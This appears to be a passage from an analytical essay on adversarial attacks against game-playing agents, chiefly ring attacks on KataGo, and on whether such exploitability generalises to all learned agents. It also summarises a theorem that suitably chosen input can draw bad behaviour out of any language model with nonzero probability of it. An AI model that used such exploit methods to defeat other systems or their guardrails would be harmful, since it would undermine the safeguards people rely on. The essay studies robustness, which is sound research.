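One observation suggests that such learning does carry over. When Wu added the newer ring attack to KataGo's training in 2024, its win rate fell faster than the original attack's had. But the two cases involved different networks and attacks, so the earlier ring training may not be the reason.

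Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require many more examples than accuracy, but their theorem fits the Go exploits only loosely. In their task, the extra examples average out noise that affects every input, whereas the Go program needs examples of a rare shape.

### Does training settle on a cheap rule?

The remaining possibility is that the games contain enough information to learn a better rule, but training stops at a worse one. The most direct evidence is that Ju and colleagues' hybrid network handled rings better than a convolutional network trained on the same games, so a better result was possible with the same data.

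The transformer's training history also fits this explanation. Tseng and colleagues found that its weakness appeared early in training and never shrank, as we might expect if it learned a simple rule early and later training put little pressure on it to replace that rule. If later training on rings only added exceptions, that would explain why defending against known attacks takes little compute and why new variants keep working. At 256 visits, a fresh adversary learned to beat the defended network in over 60% of games after 500 processor-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended one. At higher visit counts, the defended network was much harder to beat.

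The theorems about gradient descent do not establish any of this, because the fragile solutions they describe do not include a count that goes wrong only on closed loops. The results on random networks apply even less, since they require an attacker who can change every input value slightly, and a Go player can only place whole stones.

Network size is a less likely obstacle. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness applies to models that fit the noise in their training labels. The undefended KataGo has about 47 million parameters and learned from 2.9 billion recorded positions, using each about four times. It probably did not memorise the chance element in who won each game, so the law probably doesn't apply to it. A better test of the idea that the network relies on a simple rule would be to add an input showing which stones belong to one connected group and how many eyes the group really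 has. If ring attacks then failed, the weakness would lie in the network's counting.

### The theories against the facts

In the table, "predicts" means that the theory gives a reason to expect the fact, "permits" means that the fact is compatible with the theory but no more likely because of it, and "conflicts" means that the fact counts against the theory as an explanation. Except where noted, the ratings in the last three columns apply to the theory's general idea, because the formal results do not cover whole games.

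| Fact about the exploits | Geometry | Fragile features | Too few examples | Training bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Programs are almost certain that a ring in obvious danger is safe | Permits | Permits | Permits | Predicts |
| 2. Changing one or two stones can remove the error | Permits | Predicts | Permits | Predicts |
| 3. Independently trained programs share the error | Permits | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts |
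| 4. Large weak rings are rare in ordinary games | Permits | Permits | Predicts | Predicts |
| 5. Training stops known kinds of ring attack but not new ones | Permits | Permits | Permits | Predicts |
| 6. Search defeats some attacks but not the best ring attacks | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| 7. The gift attack involves no ring, only a rule that hardly ever matters | Permits | Permits | Predicts | Permits |
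| 8. Attacks take a whole game and end far from ordinary play | Conflicts | Conflicts with the formal version | Predicts | Permits |

The **geometric theory** does not explain the exploits. Its conditions do not hold for positions from real games, and it does not explain why the errors involve rings.

**Fragile features** broadly describe the exploits, but the formal theory applies only when there is a limit on how much an attacker can change the input. Nobody has tested the theory on small changes to the board.

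The theory that the networks saw **too few examples** in training is the best-supported account of how the weakness arose. However, it does not explain why a hybrid network trained on the same games does better, and unless there are very many kinds of ring, it does not explain why nine rounds of defence failed.

**Training bias** matches the most facts, but Wu proposed the counting rule after seeing the ring attack, so the theory's agreement with facts 1 and 2 is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Fact 5 is better evidence because most of the failed defences came after Wu's proposal. Training bias is the most promising explanation of why the weakness persists, but it will remain a hypothesis until someone finds the counting rule inside a network.

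The table omits the claim that no robust strategy exists because backward induction refutes it. It also omits the complexity of Go on large boards because that has no bearing on any of the eight facts.

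## Do the Go exploits license a claim about all learned agents?

The best explanations of the Go exploits concern particular programs. Their training games contained very few large weak rings, and they seem to have learned a rule that fails on such rings. A claim about all learned agents needs a further argument. One could prove a theorem that covers all agents, or show that other agents share whatever caused the failure in Go. One could also argue that Go is so favourable to robustness that failure there makes failure elsewhere likely, or that researchers have exploited enough other agents to justify a generalisation.

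### Theorems about agents

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who, at each step, shows the agent a false state chosen from a permitted set. The agent chooses its action based on the false state, but the environment responds according to the true one. They prove that there may then be no optimal policy, meaning no policy that does at least as well as every other from every starting state.

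Their example has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving takes the agent from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. Each step's reward counts for 1% less than the previous step's, so earning 1 at every step is worth 100 in total. The attacker may show the agent any of the three states.

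| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy, no attacker | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same policy, under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, under attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin, under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |

To guarantee 100 from state 2, the agent must stay no matter what it sees. It then earns nothing from state 1, where tossing a coin would have earned 50.

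This is less damaging than "no optimal policy" suggests, because a best policy does exist once we fix how likely each starting state is. If all three are equally likely, the best policy is to always stay, which averages about 67. The theorem also covers only policies without memory, which use only the current observation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) points out that agents with an incomplete view of their environment typically need to use its history. In this example, an agent that can see its rewards could ignore the observations. It stays once, and if it earns nothing, it must be in state 1, so it moves and then stays for good. That guarantees 99 from state 1 and 100 from the others, so the attacker has almost no power.

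Zhang and colleagues also prove that an attack cannot reduce the agent's expected return by more than a constant times the largest change it causes in the agent's action probabilities. With the discounting and rewards in the example, the constant is about 19,800. Since the agent can lose at most 100, this limit is informative only if the attack changes those probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

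None of this applies to KataGo, which sees the real board. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their problem from two-player games in which both sides see the true state. The result also depends on what the attacker can change. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that a best memoryless policy does exist if the agent sees the true state and the attacker instead chooses how the environment responds, from a suitable set of possibilities.

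In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assume that no permitted change takes a state to one where a different action is best. Under this assumption, the best ordinary policy is also the best policy under attack, so an optimal policy exists even with false observations. The assumption is strong, because if small permitted changes can lead, step by step, from any state to any other, the same action must be best everywhere. The result is more useful when states that call for different actions form well-separated clusters. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare in complex tasks, but in many dimensions almost every state can be close to a thin boundary, just as almost every point on a sphere is close to the equator.

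They also show why an agent trained towards the best ordinary policy can still be fragile. Suppose the states lie along a line from 0 to 1, and the agent acts wrongly only in 50 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.00001 wide. It is wrong in 0.05% of states, but an attacker who can shift its observations by 0.01 can make it act wrongly in every state. Training that minimises average error may leave such intervals. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their example, if the *maximum* error in the agent's estimates of how good each action is were small enough, the vulnerable states would be confined to a narrow region.

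*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a language model has any probability of behaving badly in a certain way, some input makes it do so. The proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved source of text and a badly behaved one. Input typical of the bad source makes the model more likely to continue in the same way. The required input length grows only logarithmically as the bad source becomes rarer, so making bad behaviour much rarer gives limited protection.

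The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The bad source must have some weight in the mixture, remain distinguishable from the good one as the text gets longer, and behave badly on average after *every* possible input. A model whose bad behaviour fades or depends on context may not contain such a source. The theorem also assumes that the model's parameters are fixed, and it does not cover methods that change the model's internal activations while it runs. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on input length could in theory act as a safeguard. They had no way to separate a real model into its two sources, so their experiments used specially trained models as stand-ins.

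Two later works also argue for general limits on language models. Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no set of guardrails is fully robust. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies training that leaves every output possible, combined with filters that have limited computing power.

These theorems do not depend on KataGo's losses. None of them covers every learned agent, and none covers a player that sees the whole board in a zero-sum game, where an unexploitable strategy exists.

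### What another agent would have to share with KataGo

If the Go programs failed because of their training, the inference extends to agents with similar training. The similarity need not include self-play, since a network trained only on human games also misjudged rings of stones. The more important similarity is that training leaves out some structure an opponent can create.

The exploits depend as much on having an opponent as on the omission. Large weak rings are so rare in ordinary games that KataGo would lose at most about one game in a thousand to this mistake if nobody tried to create them, but an adversary can create one in nearly every game. An agent that works without an opponent may have many such blind spots and rarely fail because of them.

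The attackers also had a frozen copy of KataGo to practise against. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue that this is realistic even for safety-critical systems, because developers usually test these systems and then freeze them to avoid introducing new faults. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating the victim while the attacker is learning. Restricting access to the agent could also help, but only if attackers have no similar agent to practise against. Pelrine and other players used what they learned from one Go program to beat several others.

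Finally, Go is zero-sum, so an opponent's gain always shows a failure by the victim. Gleave and colleagues avoid tasks such as driving because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in them. A car that always brakes when another cuts in front will lose time to aggressive drivers, but refusing to brake would be worse. Exploitability in such tasks is not necessarily a defect of learning.

### If robustness fails in Go, will it fail everywhere?

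One can make the favourable-case argument without identifying the cause of the vulnerability. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues list several advantages that Go offers a defender. The programs are far stronger than people, so a general lack of skill can't explain their mistakes. The attacker may only make legal moves. Every training game is adversarial, and playing well in the worst case does not conflict with playing well on average. Search also lets a program check its initial evaluation of a move against possible replies. By the time Tseng and colleagues tested their defences, the defenders knew which attack to expect, and the remedy was simple enough to explain to a novice.

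The Go programs had all these advantages and still lost, so even together the advantages do not guarantee robustness. We therefore need more reason to expect an agent to be robust than that it is superhuman or trained against an opponent.

The step to other systems is weaker. It assumes that a system without these advantages will do worse, which follows only if Go has no special disadvantages of its own. It has at least four:

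- **Tactical variety.** Ring attacks come in a huge number of kinds, which the programs seem to learn more or less separately.
- **A single training opponent.** KataGo learned mainly from games against itself. A model trained on text or images from millions of people sees much more varied habits, although its data will have gaps too.
- **All-or-nothing results.** One capture late in the game can wipe out a huge lead. In many other tasks, a mistake costs only a little or someone can reverse it.
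- **No way to ask for help.** A Go program has to act on its own judgement at every turn, whereas some systems can refer doubtful cases to a person. This would not have saved KataGo, though, because it was over 99% confident in many of the positions it misjudged.

Tseng and colleagues are right that Go is narrow if we count the attacker's options. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with the usual budget can change each of 3,072 values by up to eight steps in either direction, which gives about $17^{3072}$, or $10^{3780}$, possible changes. A Go player with 250 legal moves at each of 100 turns has about $10^{240}$ possible sequences. But the Go attacker can spend a hundred moves building whatever kind of position the victim handles worst, whereas the image attacker has to leave the pictured object recognizable.

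The favourable-case argument is therefore strongest for systems that lack Go's advantages and share its disadvantages, such as an agent that trains mainly against itself for long contests in a more complicated environment. It is weaker for a system that has varied training data and whose mistakes people can correct.

### The same kind of attack on simulated bodies

Before the work on Go, Gleave and colleagues had attacked agents that control simulated bodies in two-player contests. The victims had trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, a common remedy for the circular learning seen in rock-paper-scissors. They trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as long, and could observe only the victims' actions.

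In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stands up. It falls into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner usually falls over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers tested a runner that always saw its opponent in a typical starting position, wherever the opponent really was.

| Blocker | Wins against the ordinary runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
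|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% or less |

When the runner can't see its opponent, it does worse against an ordinary one but almost always beats the adversary. So the adversary wins because of how its body looks to the runner, without physically blocking it. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the adversary's wins. In a penalty shoot-out, however, such opponents won 30–50% of games.

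The attack was less reliable in a sumo contest between humanoids, where an adversary that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other victims, the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

When the sumo wrestlers had four-legged "ant" bodies, the adversaries won much less often. An ant's joint positions take 15 numbers to describe and a humanoid's take 24, and Gleave and colleagues take the result as support for the idea that victims are more vulnerable when the opponent controls more of their input. This is weak evidence for an effect of dimension, because the comparison has only two body types and a four-legged wrestler is probably harder to topple for purely physical reasons. Even if the geometric theorems applied, going from 15 to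 24 dimensions would bring errors only about a fifth closer. A better test would keep the humanoid bodies and vary how many of the opponent's joints the victim can observe.

The researchers then trained the runner against its adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against an ordinary blocker, and mixing in ordinary games only reduced this problem. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first had beaten the original, but they won in a different way, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues find this somewhat hopeful, because the retraining seems to have stopped attacks that merely confuse the victim. In Go, however, new adversaries mostly found new versions of the ring attack.

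These experiments make it much less likely that the Go exploits are a peculiarity of Go. They also complement each other, since the simulated athletes were not especially skilled and KataGo is superhuman. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 visits. But all the victims were neural networks trained by self-play and then kept fixed while an attacker practised. More cases of this sort would strengthen a claim about such agents but would not show much about agents that learn differently.

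### A poker strategy with almost nothing to exploit

A single counterexample refutes a claim about *all* learned agents, and poker provides one. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presented a nearly unbeatable strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. This game has $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ decision points, according to *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019). The program, Cepheus, trained on 4,800 processors for 68 days (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, 2015).

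*A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) gives the strategy's exploitability as 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand, so the best possible opponent would win about one big blind every thousand hands. According to course slides from Swarthmore, Cepheus would have a 5% chance of being ahead of that opponent after a lifetime of play. The exploitability figure is calculated exactly against the best possible opponent, whereas a better attacker might worsen the results for KataGo.

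Cepheus learned by minimising *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned by acting differently. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, which is 1 better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. The player adds these regrets to running totals and favours the actions with the highest totals. If the totals started at zero, the player would next choose scissors two-thirds of the time and paper one-third. CFR+, the algorithm used for Cepheus, resets negative totals to zero, so an action that starts to do well quickly comes back into use.

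The *average* of the strategies played during this process approaches optimal play, for a reason that takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose that player A earned $u$ per game on average during training, and that neither player could have done better by more than $\varepsilon$ per game with any single fixed strategy.
2. Then nothing A could play would earn more than $u+\varepsilon$ against B's average strategy. Optimal play therefore cannot guarantee A more than $u+\varepsilon$.
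3. Similarly, nothing B could play would hold A below $u-\varepsilon$ against A's average strategy.
4. A's average strategy therefore falls short of optimal play by at most $2\varepsilon$.

This also explains how self-play can work even when the latest strategy never settles. The learner that cycles from rock to paper to scissors is always easy to beat, but its average strategy over complete cycles plays each move a third of the time, which is optimal.

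The poker algorithm in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014) keeps a separate table entry for regret in every situation a player can face, defined by the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. It never uses what it learns about one hand as an estimate for another that looks similar, so the table can't contain a shortcut like the one Wu suspects in KataGo.

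Earlier poker programs commonly grouped hands of similar strength and solved a smaller game. According to the slides from Swarthmore, Polaris, which beat human professionals in 2008, was later found to be exploitable for about a quarter of a big bet per game. That is hundreds of times the figure for Cepheus. Like KataGo, Polaris was strong enough to beat professionals but had a large weakness that its ordinary results did not reveal.

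Cepheus is a learned system in the usual broad sense, even though it can also be described as having solved its game, because its strategy came from experience of play, through adjustable numbers that nobody set by hand. A stricter definition, under which a learned system must generalise to situations it has never met, would exclude Cepheus, but it would also narrow the claim about all learned agents to a claim about agents that generalise.

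One could also defend the universal claim by pointing out that Cepheus is still exploitable to some degree, but this makes the claim trivial, because almost any approximate solution falls slightly short of perfect play.

### Aiming for unexploitable play in larger games

Cepheus's method does not scale to Go, because a table cannot hold an entry for every Go position. A Go program therefore has to generalise. Even two-player hold'em without fixed bet sizes has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Programs have beaten professionals at that game too, but Polaris showed that beating professionals does not measure exploitability.

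Other training methods aim for optimal play without listing every situation. Tseng and colleagues point to DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego by a method designed to approach unexploitable play. Stratego's tree of possible games is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's. They also suggest PSRO, which builds a population of strategies by repeatedly training a new one to beat a mixture of the existing ones. Training with either method might uncover attacks like the ring attack and produce agents that resist them.

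Their theoretical guarantees do not settle whether they would. PSRO, for example, relies on finding good responses to the current population. In a large game, another learning program has to search for those responses, and if it never finds the strategy of surrounding a ring, the population won't include it. The search can also take a lot of compute, as it did for Wang and colleagues' main adversary, and PSRO would have to train many such opponents. Nobody can calculate exact exploitability in games this large, so the best evidence would come from using a lot of compute to train an attacker against a frozen copy of the system, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

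### The claim that survives

The Go results do support a conditional claim. It applies to an agent in a competitive setting that meets three conditions:

1. It faces far more situations than it can train on, so it has to generalise.
2. Its training rarely includes some structure that an opponent can bring about and that matters to the result.
3. The opponent can practise at length against a fixed copy of the agent or a close relative.

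For such an agent, excellent average performance is little evidence of robustness. Until someone has seriously tried and failed to find an exploit, it is reasonable to expect that one exists and would take much less compute to find than the agent took to train.

This is an expectation based on cases, so an agent could meet all three conditions and still be robust. It might learn a rule that also works for the missing structure, as people do with rings. The second condition is hard to check in advance. Large weak rings were absent from KataGo's training for years before anyone knew they mattered, and a developer cannot list every structure a program has not seen.

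Testing the claim means attacking an agent, and the result depends on how much compute the attacker uses. Adversaries beat the defended versions of KataGo with about a quarter or less of the compute used to train them, so a failed attack that used much less than that would be weak evidence that an agent is robust. An agent would be good evidence against the claim if it met the three conditions and withstood several independent attackers, each using as much compute as the agent's own training.
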